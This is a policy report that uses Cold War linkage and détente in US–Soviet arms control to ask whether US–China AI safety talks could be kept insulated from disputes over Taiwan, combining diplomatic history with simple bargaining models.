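# Cold War Linkage and Détente as a Precedent for Keeping US–China AI Talks Separate from Taiwan

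## The question and the background it needs

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they opposed each other in Berlin, Vietnam, the Middle East, Africa and Afghanistan. American administrations dealt with this overlap in two ways, and few kept to either for long. They could make progress on one issue depend on Soviet conduct on another, which was called linkage, or keep talks on one issue going whatever happened on another, which this report calls insulation.

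Washington and Beijing now face a similar choice. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and told the American side to do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid major disruptions to relations, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

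Should US–China AI talks continue if a crisis over Taiwan breaks out, and can they? Whether they should depends on what either government could gain by stopping them and what both would lose. Whether they can is harder to answer, because either government can link the talks to Taiwan without the other's agreement. Even if Washington resolved to keep talking, Beijing could refuse, and it has broken off other talks over Taiwan before.

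### Arms control and détente

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons between states that remain rivals. Unlike disarmament in the ordinary sense, it leaves the parties expecting to keep most of their weapons and to go on distrusting each other. Washington and Moscow wanted to make nuclear war less likely, above all a war that one side might start for fear that the other was about to strike first. They also wanted to avoid paying for an arms race that neither could expect to win. In a January 1969 message to Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Moscow offered to work for agreements on disarmament but warned that it would match any new American build-up. The message appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XII, Soviet Union* (2006), the State Department's edition of the diplomatic record.

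Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt wrote that month, in a paper in the same volume, that by discussing strategic weapons, each government would learn how its own military decisions drove the other's. He thought this was worth having whatever the prospects for specific agreements. If he was right, suspending talks gives up some of that understanding even when no agreement is close, and counting treaties signed or lost will understate the harm.

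The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran from 1969 to 1979, as Bodovitz recounts in *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat* (2026). They dealt with the long-range weapons that each country could use to strike the other's homeland. SALT I, signed in Moscow in May 1972, consisted of two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, because defences on one side were expected to push the other to build more missiles to get through them. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIII, SALT II* documents how Presidents Nixon, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter then tried to replace that freeze with a formal treaty. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set equal ceilings on the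 two sides' missiles and bombers. The Senate never approved it, though both governments broadly kept to its limits into the mid-1980s.

Intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) were a separate subject. These missiles could reach targets across Europe or much of Asia but could not cross the ocean between the Soviet and American heartlands. The INF treaty of December 1987 went further than SALT by eliminating a whole class of weapon, all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

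Détente, a French word for the easing of tension, refers to the improvement in US–Soviet relations in the 1970s. The Office of the Historian's *Nixon's Foreign Policy* dates the period from the 1972 summit, but a start date of about 1969 would include the opening of the SALT arms control talks and Nixon's stated move from confrontation to negotiation. Besides arms control, détente brought summits and trade. The arms control specialist Raymond Garthoff, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, called SALT its "flagship". The two powers continued to back opposite sides in proxy wars and disagreed about how much restraint the new relationship required in them.

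### What linkage can mean

Nixon set out his version of linkage in a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers on 4 February 1969. He wrote that the previous administration had sought agreement wherever it saw a mutual interest with Moscow and had tried to "insulate" that agreement from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges, but on the great issues he wanted political and military questions to advance together, at least far enough for Moscow to see that Washington connected them. He worried that Soviet leaders would use arms talks to ease the pressure that their conduct elsewhere would otherwise bring on them. He also said he did not mean to tie specific points of one negotiation artificially to specific points of another, so the founding statement of linkage left him considerable flexibility.

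The argument for insulating arms talks from other disputes is that two countries that might stumble into nuclear war most need to talk about it when their relations are worst. Three days after the letter, Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, urged Nixon and Kissinger to arrange the missile talks as fast as possible and not to make their opening wait on Soviet political concessions. Officials also spoke of "compartmentalizing" relations with Moscow. Sonnenfeldt recommended doing so where it suited American interests, which made it a tactic to use or drop case by case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned in a similar way after the Shenzhen meeting. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying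 that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. He was speaking about the technological race and gave no assurance about Taiwan.

"Linkage" in these debates covers three different practices, and much of the argument over whether it works comes from running them together.

One form of linkage is a demand in advance, in which one government wants talks and the other sets a condition for starting them. On 2 January 1969 Kissinger told Boris Sedov, a Soviet contact in Washington, that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed itself to strategic arms talks. Such a demand assumes that the other side wants the talks enough to meet it and is able to do so. Soviet diplomats disputed the second assumption. One of them told a White House emissary later that month that Moscow had only limited influence over the communist forces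 in South Vietnam and over the Arab governments. He added that his government was highly sensitive to any hint that Washington was using one subject to "blackmail" it on another. He nonetheless thought Moscow would open talks on all the subjects at once, on the understanding that they were related. The Soviets therefore objected more to the crude form of the demand than to the idea that the issues were related.

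Suspending talks can be part of the punishment for something the other side has already done. In the summer of 1968 Moscow told Washington that it was ready to begin strategic missile talks in Geneva on 30 September. On the night of 20–21 August Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The United States put off the talks and never formally answered the Soviet proposal. A punishment like this can warn against another invasion, but it can do little about the one that has already happened unless the government imposing it says what would end it, which turns the punishment into a demand. Suspension also hurts the government that imposes it if that government wanted the talks, as the United States did.

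A president who wants to keep the issues apart may lose the support of a public or legislature that links them. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators who have just watched a Soviet intervention on the news may refuse to vote for a treaty with Moscow, however good its terms. In his instructions for talks with Soviet leaders in 1978, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Carter warned that unless détente became more comprehensive and more reciprocal, the political environment would deteriorate and SALT would suffer. The instructions also said that détente "cannot be compartmentalized". A Soviet reader could not be sure whether this was an honest forecast about American politics or a threat phrased as one.

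A president controls whether arms talks continue, but not whether the resulting treaty is ratified. In 1978 the Federation of American Scientists, which had long worked for disarmament, attacked linkage and complained that its supporters would tie even the conduct of the SALT negotiations, not just ratification, to Soviet behaviour in Africa. A president can send negotiators to Geneva every week of a crisis, but no promise to insulate the talks binds the Senate.

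Carter's advisers disagreed about how to weigh Soviet conduct in Africa against arms control. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, held that an arms agreement mattered far more than American frustration over the Soviet presence there. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, feared that an intervention in Ethiopia without consequences would embolden Moscow elsewhere on the continent. Vance and Carter did raise Africa with Soviet officials several times, which made relations worse, according to the Office of the Historian. But the negotiators kept meeting. In the American Presidency Project's transcript of a news conference in late February 1979, a reporter asked Carter why his treasury secretary was in Beijing negotiating trade agreements just after China had attacked Vietnam. Carter replied that the United States had no bilateral quarrel with China, so it could condemn the attack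 and continue the trade talks. He also said that the SALT talks had "never been interrupted nor delayed" by disagreement over Soviet dealings with other countries.

Soviet leaders linked issues too. The same FAS essay observed that they regarded SALT as tied to détente and thought it should be. An American who wanted to keep arms talks separate from everything else therefore had to persuade both the US and Soviet governments.

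### Crises and arms talks, 1958–1988

The table sets the main crises beside what was happening in arms control at the time.

| Date | Crisis or quarrel | Arms talks |
|---|---|---|
| November 1958 | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gives the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin | Talks on a nuclear test ban, four weeks old, continue in Geneva |
| August 1961 | East Germany seals the border in Berlin | Moscow resumes nuclear tests on 1 September after a pause of nearly three years |
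| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | Washington, London and Moscow sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963 |
| August 1968 | Warsaw Pact forces invade Czechoslovakia | Washington puts off missile talks planned for September; SALT opens in November 1969 |
| May 1972 | The United States mines North Vietnam's harbours | Nixon goes to Moscow and signs SALT I the same month |
| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war; Washington puts its forces on alert | SALT II talks continue |
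| 1977–78 | Soviet and Cuban intervention in Ethiopia | SALT II talks continue while Carter's advisers argue over linkage |
| December 1979 | Soviet forces invade Afghanistan | Carter asks the Senate in January to put off action on SALT II, signed in June |
| December 1981 | Poland's government imposes martial law | INF talks, which opened in November, continue |
| September–November 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner | INF talks continue until new American missiles reach Europe in November; Soviet negotiators then walk out |
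| March 1985 | The Soviet war in Afghanistan is in its sixth year | New talks on nuclear and space weapons open in Geneva |
| December 1987–May 1988 | Soviet troops are still in Afghanistan and begin to leave in May 1988 | The two leaders sign the INF treaty in December; the Senate approves it in May |

Two events in the same row need not be cause and effect. The Soviets walked out in 1983 over the American missiles under negotiation, not over the airliner. A severe enough crisis can also start talks as well as stop them, contrary to what a simple account of linkage would predict. The Cuban crisis paved the way for the first nuclear arms control agreements, as TheCollector's *5 Events That Characterized Cold War Détente* notes.

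### Taiwan and the Taiwan Relations Act

Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and currency. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but claims it as part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States recognised Beijing as the government of China on 1 January 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later.

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in the spring of 1979 to take the treaty's place. The act makes it American policy to supply Taiwan with the weapons it needs to defend itself, and to maintain the United States' own capacity to resist the use of force against the island. It calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means a matter of "grave concern" to the United States. If a threat arises, the president must promptly inform Congress, and the two must then decide on a response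 under the Constitution. The act neither obliges the United States to fight nor rules it out, so Beijing has to allow for possible American intervention and Taipei cannot count on it.

The act also means that friction over Taiwan can arise without a crisis. Arms sales recur, each one can bring a Chinese protest, and a president who wanted to stop the sales to improve relations would have to answer to a Congress that wrote the policy into law. The communiqués that Washington and Beijing issued in 1972 and 1982 manage this disagreement without settling it. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Hours earlier, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

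Taiwan is a sovereignty dispute, which here means that at least one side holds that the matter lies inside its own territory and is not open to bargaining. Most of the Cold War disputes in the table were different. Moscow could send fewer weapons to Hanoi, or withdraw its troops from Afghanistan, without giving up any claim to Soviet territory. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and American arms sales there as interference in its domestic affairs. Some Americans want their own government to be equally firm. Before the September summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* urged Trump to tell Xi that Taiwan's security needs and American law would govern decisions on arms sales, and that these would not serve as leverage in any negotiation. A demand in advance requires something the other side is prepared to trade, and both governments have strong reasons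 to say they will not bargain over Taiwan.

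## When tying two issues together gives leverage

How much leverage a government gains by tying two issues together depends on what each side stands to lose. In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) used two-player games with two choices per player to work out which situations lend themselves to linkage. In the bluntest form of linkage, government A threatens to end arms talks with government B unless B changes its conduct elsewhere, for instance by withdrawing its advisers from a proxy war.

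### The threat to stop talking

Let V be the value of the talks to B, and C the loss B would suffer by making the change. If B gives way, it loses C but keeps the talks. If B refuses, it loses nothing immediately, but it loses V if A then carries out its threat to stop the talks. B cannot be sure that A would do so, because A would also lose its own gains from the talks. Let p be B's estimate of the probability that A will stop them. B's expected loss from refusing is then p × V, so B gives way only if p × V is greater than C.

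The numbers in the table, like the others in this section's examples, are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| Value of the talks to B (V) | Cost of the change to B (C) | B's belief that A will act (p) | Expected loss from refusing (p × V) | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | Gives way |
| 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 3 | Refuses |
| 10 | 100 | Anything up to 1 | At most 10 | Refuses |

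When C is 4, B complies if it puts the probability that A will end the talks above 0.4, and refuses if it puts it below. A government in A's position might therefore work hard to seem determined. When C is 100, as it might be for a sovereignty issue, seeming determined doesn't help. Even if B is certain that A will end the talks, it loses 10 by refusing and 100 by complying. If Beijing values its claim to Taiwan and the AI dialogue in anything like these proportions, Washington cannot use the dialogue to make Beijing give up the claim.

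C is how much Beijing would lose by meeting a particular demand about Taiwan, so it varies from one demand to another. It might be 100 for renouncing the claim to Taiwan but 4 for flying fewer military aircraft near the island for a month, provided Beijing could do so quietly. If Washington asked for fewer flights in public, C would rise, because complying would look like admitting that Washington has a say in the matter.

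B's estimate of p, the chance that A will carry out its threat, depends on how much A gains from the talks. Once B has refused, the threat has failed, and carrying it out only hurts A unless A has some further reason to do so, such as anger at home or a wish to be believed next time. Suppose B thinks this further reason could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to A, with every value equally likely. If A gains 5 from the talks, B will put p at 0.5. If A gains 7, B will put p at 0.3. The same threat therefore succeeds when A is moderately interested in the talks but fails when A is keen on them.

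### Who can put pressure on whom

Either side can threaten to leave the talks, but the side that wants them more is the one open to pressure, even if it thought of linkage first. Suppose the talks are worth 10 to A and only 3 to B, and the further reasons again range from 0 to 10. If A threatens to leave, B does not believe the threat and would lose only 3 if A did leave. If B threatens to leave, A sees a 0.7 chance that B will go and so an expected loss of 7. A would therefore accept any demand that left it worse off by less than 7.

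Governments therefore have a reason to look less interested in talks than they are. When Nixon held back arms talks in 1969, he could hope for Soviet concessions only if Moscow believed he could do without the talks. Similarly, if Washington visibly wants the AI dialogue more than Beijing does, Beijing can ask for a moderate concession, such as holding back an arms package for Taiwan, and may well get it. An American demand that touched Chinese sovereignty would fail whichever side wanted the dialogue more.

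A government can protect itself by making concessions harder for itself to grant. The Taiwan Relations Act does this to some extent for Washington, but it leaves the president considerable discretion over the timing of arms sales, and delaying a sale is politically easier than cancelling it.

### Insulation as a promise

Insulating the talks amounts to a promise by both sides not to threaten them over other issues. No court will enforce that promise, so it lasts only as long as each side expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it.

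Suppose a government gains v from each round of talks, and a threat would gain it g once but end the talks for good. Future rounds count for less than present ones, partly because governments are impatient and partly because the talks may collapse anyway. The next round is therefore worth v × d, where d is a number between 0 and 1, the round after that is worth v × d², and so on. Together, the future rounds are worth v × d/(1 − d). The government keeps its promise when this total is at least g.

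If the talks bring 2 in each round (v = 2) and d = 0.8, their future is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2, or 8. A government would then keep its promise if a threat could win it 6, but break it if a threat could win it 12. For it to keep its promise in the second case, the talks would have to bring 3 in each round, or d would have to rise to about 0.86.

A crisis tends to make the promise harder to keep, because it raises what a government might win by a threat and makes each side doubt that the talks will last. If that doubt lowers d from 0.8 to 0.6, the future of the talks is worth only 3, and a gain of 6 is enough to make a government break the promise. Two governments may sincerely agree in a quiet year to keep AI talks separate from Taiwan, but the agreement can fail in a crisis if it stops suiting even one of them, because the condition has to hold for each government separately.

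The size of g depends on whether the other side would give way. Washington would gain little by threatening to stop the AI dialogue over Beijing's claim to Taiwan, because Beijing would refuse to give way, so Washington has little temptation to try. Beijing is more tempted to make such a threat if it expects Washington to make a moderate concession. This assumes that governments stop talks to obtain something. A government may also stop them to punish the other side or to satisfy opinion at home, and g is then the value it places on those results.

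Making the talks more valuable and longer lasting could discourage cheating, but it could also delay agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that the longer governments expect to live with an arrangement, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms.

There is also a respectable case for deliberately tying issues together. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) models governments that respond to a breach on one issue by ending cooperation on another. If the incentive to cooperate is stronger than necessary on one issue and too weak on the other, the surplus can make up the shortfall. The paper mainly covers links between domestic and international bargains, but the reasoning also works for two international issues. Suppose a government would gain 6 by breaking its commitments in one set of talks and 9 by breaking a second agreement,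 and would lose future cooperation worth 8 in each case. If the two are separate, the second agreement fails. If they are tied together, breaking both gains the government 15 and loses it 16, so both survive.

If the second temptation rises from 9 to 12, a government that breaks both agreements gains 18 and still loses 16, so the talks, which would have survived alone, collapse along with the other agreement. Taiwan looks more like this case, on a far larger scale. The prospect of war and, for Beijing, of losing the island matters so much that an extra 8 could change only a very close decision. Linking the AI talks to Taiwan would also expose them to every quarrel over the island.

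### Packages that benefit both sides

Governments also link issues because both sides want the combined deal. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicised linkage proposals looked like attempts to extend a strong bargaining position, or a veto, from one area to others. They used the economics of exchange to show that linkage can also let governments reach more agreements that benefit both. Willett (1980), in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, added that this may matter most where one government cannot simply pay the other for its consent. Linkage then works by pairing an issue that benefits one government with an issue that benefits the other.

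Suppose an inspection agreement would leave country A better off by 6 and country B worse off by 2, while a trade agreement would leave A worse off by 2 and B better off by 5. Each country would block the agreement that leaves it worse off. If they sign both, A gains 4 and B gains 3 without either having to threaten the other.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied the effects of adding issues to a negotiation or removing them. Either move can let one side gain through the use of power. It can also create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, which is the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If A insists on a sovereignty clause that would leave B worse off than with no deal, B won't sign. Removing the clause makes a deal possible again, and insulating the AI dialogue from Taiwan works the same way. Negotiators might still want to discuss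 several AI questions at once so that each side has something to gain. Sebenius cautioned that unforeseen connections between issues, the complexity of a larger agenda, and the time and expense of negotiating it can upset these calculations.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, noted that scholars widely said linking issues helps negotiators reach agreement, but had offered little systematic evidence beyond a few case studies. Poast assembled data on European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including the failed ones, and compared similar negotiations with and without an offer of linkage. Adding an economic offer raised the chance of agreement by about 36 percentage points. This large effect comes from offers between prospective allies, so it is little evidence of how well threats work between rivals.

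### Offers that look like weakness

In a crisis, even a generous offer to link two issues may backfire. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that such an offer may signal weakness as well as willingness to compromise (reported in Trager 2010, *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*). In Morrow's model, one government can offer to bring a second issue into a dispute over a single issue. The government receiving the offer does not know how the other rates its prospects in a war, and it can gain an advantage by attacking first. A government confident about war would have less need to make concessions, so the receiver may suspect that the offer comes from weakness. Governments that foresee this do not propose compromises that both sides might have accepted.

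Trager accepts that this can happen but thinks it depends on what negotiators believe about each other. If everyone takes an offer to compromise as weakness, nobody makes one, so experience never corrects the belief. Where negotiators do not see compromise as weakness, having several issues in dispute can make a government more credible, because conceding one issue lends weight to its stand on another.

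In one worked example, a government that makes a threat gets 50 from peace on its own terms and 20 from war. Losing an important issue subtracts 35 from the value of peace, and losing an unimportant one subtracts 5. There are two issues, and the other side thinks each has a 60% chance of being important to the government. If only the first issue matters to the government and it says so, the other side can believe it completely and concedes that issue alone, which leaves the government with 45. If it lied and claimed to care about both, it would have a 64% chance of winning both and a 36% chance of war, worth 39.2 on average. The government does better by being honest because the lie risks a war over an issue it hardly cares about. A claim that both issues matter is less convincing, since governments that would fight for neither also make it. But it still raises the other side's estimate of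 the chance that the government will fight unless it wins both, from 36% to 69%.

Kennedy used this kind of reasoning in Vienna in 1961. To convince Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin, he told him, "We are not now talking about Laos." Similarly, Beijing's insistence that Taiwan comes first among its core interests should be more convincing if Beijing is visibly flexible on other issues.

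Morrow's argument gives Washington and Beijing a reason to settle the status of the AI dialogue before a crisis. If, during a confrontation over Taiwan, one government offered to ease military pressure in exchange for continued talks, the other might conclude that the government making the offer was frightened. Continuing the talks on a schedule that both had already accepted would reveal much less.

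### Legislatures, allies, reputation and misperception

The arithmetic so far treats each government as a single decision-maker, which Willett warned could mislead. An American president shares control with Congress. Congress may carry out a threat that the president would rather drop, which makes the threat more believable, but it may also refuse to reward a concession. Let s be the chance that the talks fail even after B yields. B now yields only if (p − s) × V is greater than C. In the first row of the table, where B yielded, setting s at 0.2 reduces the expected benefit to 3, which is less than the C of 4, so B refuses. Carter had a similar problem in 1978 because he could not assure Moscow that restraint in Africa would win the Senate's votes for SALT II.

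Presidents have a good deal of control over which issues are linked. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models a president who can propose packages that Congress and a foreign government may each veto. Nixon's administration got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. Textiles from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American industry, yet Nixon and Kissinger resisted every attempt, inside and outside the administration, to link trade to security in those places. Musgrave concluded that a president's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. That supports keeping AI talks separate from Taiwan, at least when the talks do not end in a treaty needing a Senate vote.

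Third parties also complicate linkage. If Washington delayed arms for Taiwan to save the AI dialogue, Taiwan would bear much of the harm, and other governments that rely on American protection would take note. Washington could not count on allies to strengthen a threat of its own, either. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* reports that repeated statistical tests find either no relation or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of economic sanctions. Sanctions differ from talks, but the result gives reason to doubt that a broader coalition automatically adds pressure.

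Rivals expect further disputes, so they have more to lose by conceding. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, argued that adversaries often use sanctions against each other but rarely win concessions, while allies are slow to use them but can win substantial concessions when they do. B may fear that conceding, which loses it 4 in the table, will also bring further demands. If B counts that danger as a loss of 3, conceding loses it 7 in total, and a credible threat to impose a loss of 5 is no longer enough to make it concede.

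A government that makes a threat also risks its own reputation. Trager recounts the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that if Lyndon Johnson had made a threat over Czechoslovakia in 1968 without being resolved to carry it out, the United States could have gained a reputation for bluffing and weakened its position in Berlin.

Finally, governments misread each other. Morrow's *The strategic setting of choices* (1999) presented the study of signals and commitments as an improvement on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work, which stressed misperception. The two approaches can be compatible, since p is only a belief and A has to guess it. If A guesses 0.5 and p is actually 0.3, A makes a threat that it expects to succeed, and B refuses. A must then back down or end talks that both sides wanted.

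Misjudgements of this kind also distort the historical record. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) points out that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they begin. Most successful coercion should therefore end at the threat stage, and the same should be true of arms talks. Historians' lists of suspended talks will include many threats that failed, but threats that worked are harder to find because they may have left only a remark in a diplomat's notes.

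## Withholding arms talks to change Soviet conduct abroad, 1969–1972

When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, Soviet leaders wanted strategic arms talks and he had not yet agreed to them. He and Kissinger tried to make the talks conditional on Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. They got very little, and the talks opened in November anyway. In May 1972, two weeks before Nixon was due in Moscow, the United States mined the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Soviet leaders now had to decide whether to make arms control depend on American conduct. They received Nixon and signed SALT I.

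### What Washington asked for

Before the inauguration, in a conversation with Boris Sedov on 2 January 1969, Kissinger made progress in Vietnam and the Middle East a condition for arms talks. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970* (2006) identifies Sedov as a KGB officer who was officially a counsellor at the Soviet embassy. Sedov asked whether a recent Soviet proposal for an Arab–Israeli settlement would count as a sign of good faith, and Kissinger said he would have to study it. Kissinger did not say how much progress would be enough, so Moscow had no way to know when it had met the condition.

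Sedov also wanted Nixon's inaugural address to mention open channels to Moscow. Kissinger told him that this would be easier if Moscow were more cooperative on Vietnam. Two days later Kissinger advised Nixon to include the line, but to wait until 17 January to tell Sedov, in case Sedov offered something before then. Nixon agreed, and promised in the address that "our lines of communication will be open".

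Sonnenfeldt's paper of 14 January also recommended delay, but for different reasons. He thought the administration needed time to make its own assessment of the strategic balance, and that the European allies, especially the West Germans, needed reassurance that Washington would not forget the weapons aimed at them. He wanted Moscow to be told that these were the reasons. He advised approaching the Soviets with aloofness rather than great zeal, but he did not propose delaying the talks over Vietnam. His remark about compartmentalizing came in a passage on Czechoslovakia. He wrote that further gross Soviet intervention there would hold back a businesslike relationship, but that the diplomatic snubs Washington had used to show its indignation had probably outlived their purpose.

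Nixon had more ambitious plans for the talks. On 25 January he told the National Security Council that he needed Soviet help to make Hanoi change its policy, and that talking about strategic arms was "certainly the carrot". In his letter of 4 February to Rogers and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, he applied linkage directly to the missile talks. He wrote that their timing should depend partly on progress in calming the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, even if that meant waiting longer than the technical review required. In public, the administration should leave open the possibility that there would be no talks at all. He reasoned that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another could not last long side by side, a claim his own conduct in May 1972 would severely test.

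Nixon was much milder face to face with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who came to the White House on 17 February after two days with Brezhnev and the other top leaders outside Moscow. Dobrynin said his government was ready to begin missile talks now and could discuss the Middle East at the same time. Nixon replied that arms talks need not wait for larger political settlements, and that he wanted the two governments to work in parallel on defusing Vietnam and the Middle East. Dobrynin agreed that progress in one area would affect others, but thought it unwise to begin with the hardest problems. He also handed over a note offering discussions on Vietnam, the Middle East, Europe and strategic arms.

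"In other words, we have the 'linkage,'" Kissinger wrote to Nixon the next day. "Our problem is how to play it." This was optimistic, because the Soviet leaders had agreed to discuss everything at once but not to change their conduct. On Vietnam, their note called for the complete withdrawal of American troops. Kissinger believed that the Soviets were anxious about the weapons Nixon might build, and he hoped to use that anxiety to make them deal seriously with Vietnam and the Middle East.

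American officials had already recognised the weakness in this plan, which was that even the Soviet leaders who favoured arms talks were unlikely to make political concessions just to get them started. An interdepartmental group included this point among its arguments against any explicit linkage in a paper for the National Security Council, also dated 18 February. The paper laid out several degrees of linkage. Washington could refuse arms talks only after a major act of aggression, as it had after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. It could move arms and political talks forward together and judge Moscow by whether it was using its influence constructively, since neither superpower could guarantee what Hanoi or Cairo would accept. Or it could insist on political settlements first. The council never discussed the paper, and somebody wrote "Overtaken by specific policy decisions" on the memorandum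 that had commissioned it.

### The offer of April 1969

Kissinger made the boldest attempt to trade arms talks for Soviet help on Vietnam that spring. He wanted to send Cyrus Vance, later Carter's secretary of state, to Moscow to open the strategic arms talks and, at the same time, meet secretly with a North Vietnamese negotiator. Nixon had little faith in the idea but let Kissinger propose it to Dobrynin.

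Kissinger read out the terms on 14 April. Nixon was willing to begin arms talks and to consider meetings at the highest level. On an advance copy, Nixon had added that he would discuss broadly relaxing trade restrictions. But a Vietnam settlement was "the key to everything". The two sides would agree on a ceasefire, the withdrawal of all outside forces and a separate South Vietnam for at least five years. The National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement in the South, could take part in politics if it gave up force. The draft allowed six weeks for this, and Nixon wrote that two months might be more realistic.

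Dobrynin took copious notes and asked whether this meant that, without a settlement in Vietnam, Washington would neither continue the Middle East discussions nor begin the arms talks. Kissinger answered that the United States was prepared to keep talking but would take measures that might create "a complicated situation". Dobrynin asked whether these might involve Soviet ships. Kissinger said only that many measures were under study.

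With that answer, Kissinger had switched from threatening to withhold the talks to threatening to escalate the war. Dobrynin had little reason to fear the original threat anyway. Two weeks earlier he had attended a meeting where Secretary of State Rogers told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington attached no conditions to any of these subjects and would deal with each separately.

Dobrynin promised to get the proposal to Hanoi within 24 hours, though he warned that Hanoi often did not answer Soviet messages. He said Moscow might recommend steps to the North Vietnamese but would never threaten to cut off their supplies. China was already accusing the Soviet Union of betraying Hanoi, and Soviet leaders could not risk facing other communist parties with that charge against them. Moscow supplied much of North Vietnam's equipment, so Dobrynin was admitting that it had a means of pressure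 and would not use it. Kissinger recalled in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that Moscow never replied to the proposal or even acknowledged it.

### How the talks began without the concession

The State Department had wanted to start talks early and kept pushing for them. On 5 May Llewellyn Thompson, acting on instructions, told Dobrynin that Rogers hoped to discuss a date and place within days. Kissinger complained to Nixon that this came before the president had made his decision, according to a footnote in the Office of the Historian's *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel; Dialogue on the Middle East* (2006). Dobrynin told Thompson the same evening that the delay was doing harm. He said he had once been optimistic about an agreement, but the wait and American charges that Moscow was preparing for a first strike had created great suspicion there. On 11 June Rogers offered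 to begin the talks on 30 or 31 July, according to the Office of the Historian.

Kissinger himself undercut the pressure that withholding talks was meant to create. In a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* written after 21 May, he told Nixon to expect impatience from Moscow and from critics at home. He advised telling both that Washington was not deliberately delaying and that so large an undertaking needed careful preparation. That was a sensible answer to senators, but it gave Moscow no reason to think that a concession would shorten the wait.

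The critics at home mattered because Nixon wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, a missile defence system. In August the Senate nearly stopped it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie. A president asking for new weapons could not easily explain why he refused to discuss limiting them. *The Double Game*, by the historian James Cameron, uses declassified conversations to show how Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggled to reconcile their own convictions about the arms race with public pressures (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). In Cameron's account, Nixon believed in American superiority but faced a Congress that would no longer pay for it.

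European governments wanted Washington to consult them before making formal proposals, which took time. But Nixon's talk of connecting missiles with other issues made some of them fear a general Soviet–American settlement negotiated without them. Their concerns were a reason for him to prepare carefully, but hardly a reason to wait for progress on Vietnam before starting arms talks.

Kissinger (1969) reported to Nixon in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969* that, on the day of Rogers's offer, Dobrynin was impressed by how deliberately the administration had moved. It had first created a general atmosphere, then taken up the Middle East and Vietnam, and only then offered arms talks. Dobrynin may have meant the compliment, or he may have been flattering a man he expected to deal with for years. He was praising the order of the agenda in either case, and Moscow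 had made no concessions in Vietnam.

Moscow was also slow to accept, letting the July date pass and agreeing only in October. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII, SALT I, 1969–1972*. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had ranked Helsinki last among the possible sites.

### Moscow names its own price, 1970–1971

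Within a year Nixon was seeking a summit in Moscow. American and South Vietnamese forces had entered Cambodia in the spring of 1970, his popularity had fallen sharply, and he hoped a summit would disarm the antiwar movement. Dobrynin, who had hinted at a summit in January, now stalled. He brought up the Middle East, arms talks, Southeast Asia and a conference on European security, and Kissinger took each as a demand to be met in return for a summit. "They were playing our game of 1969", Kissinger wrote later. He admitted that Washington escaped a premature and damaging summit only because Moscow asked for too much. This account comes from the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), in which department historians drew heavily on Kissinger's memoirs.

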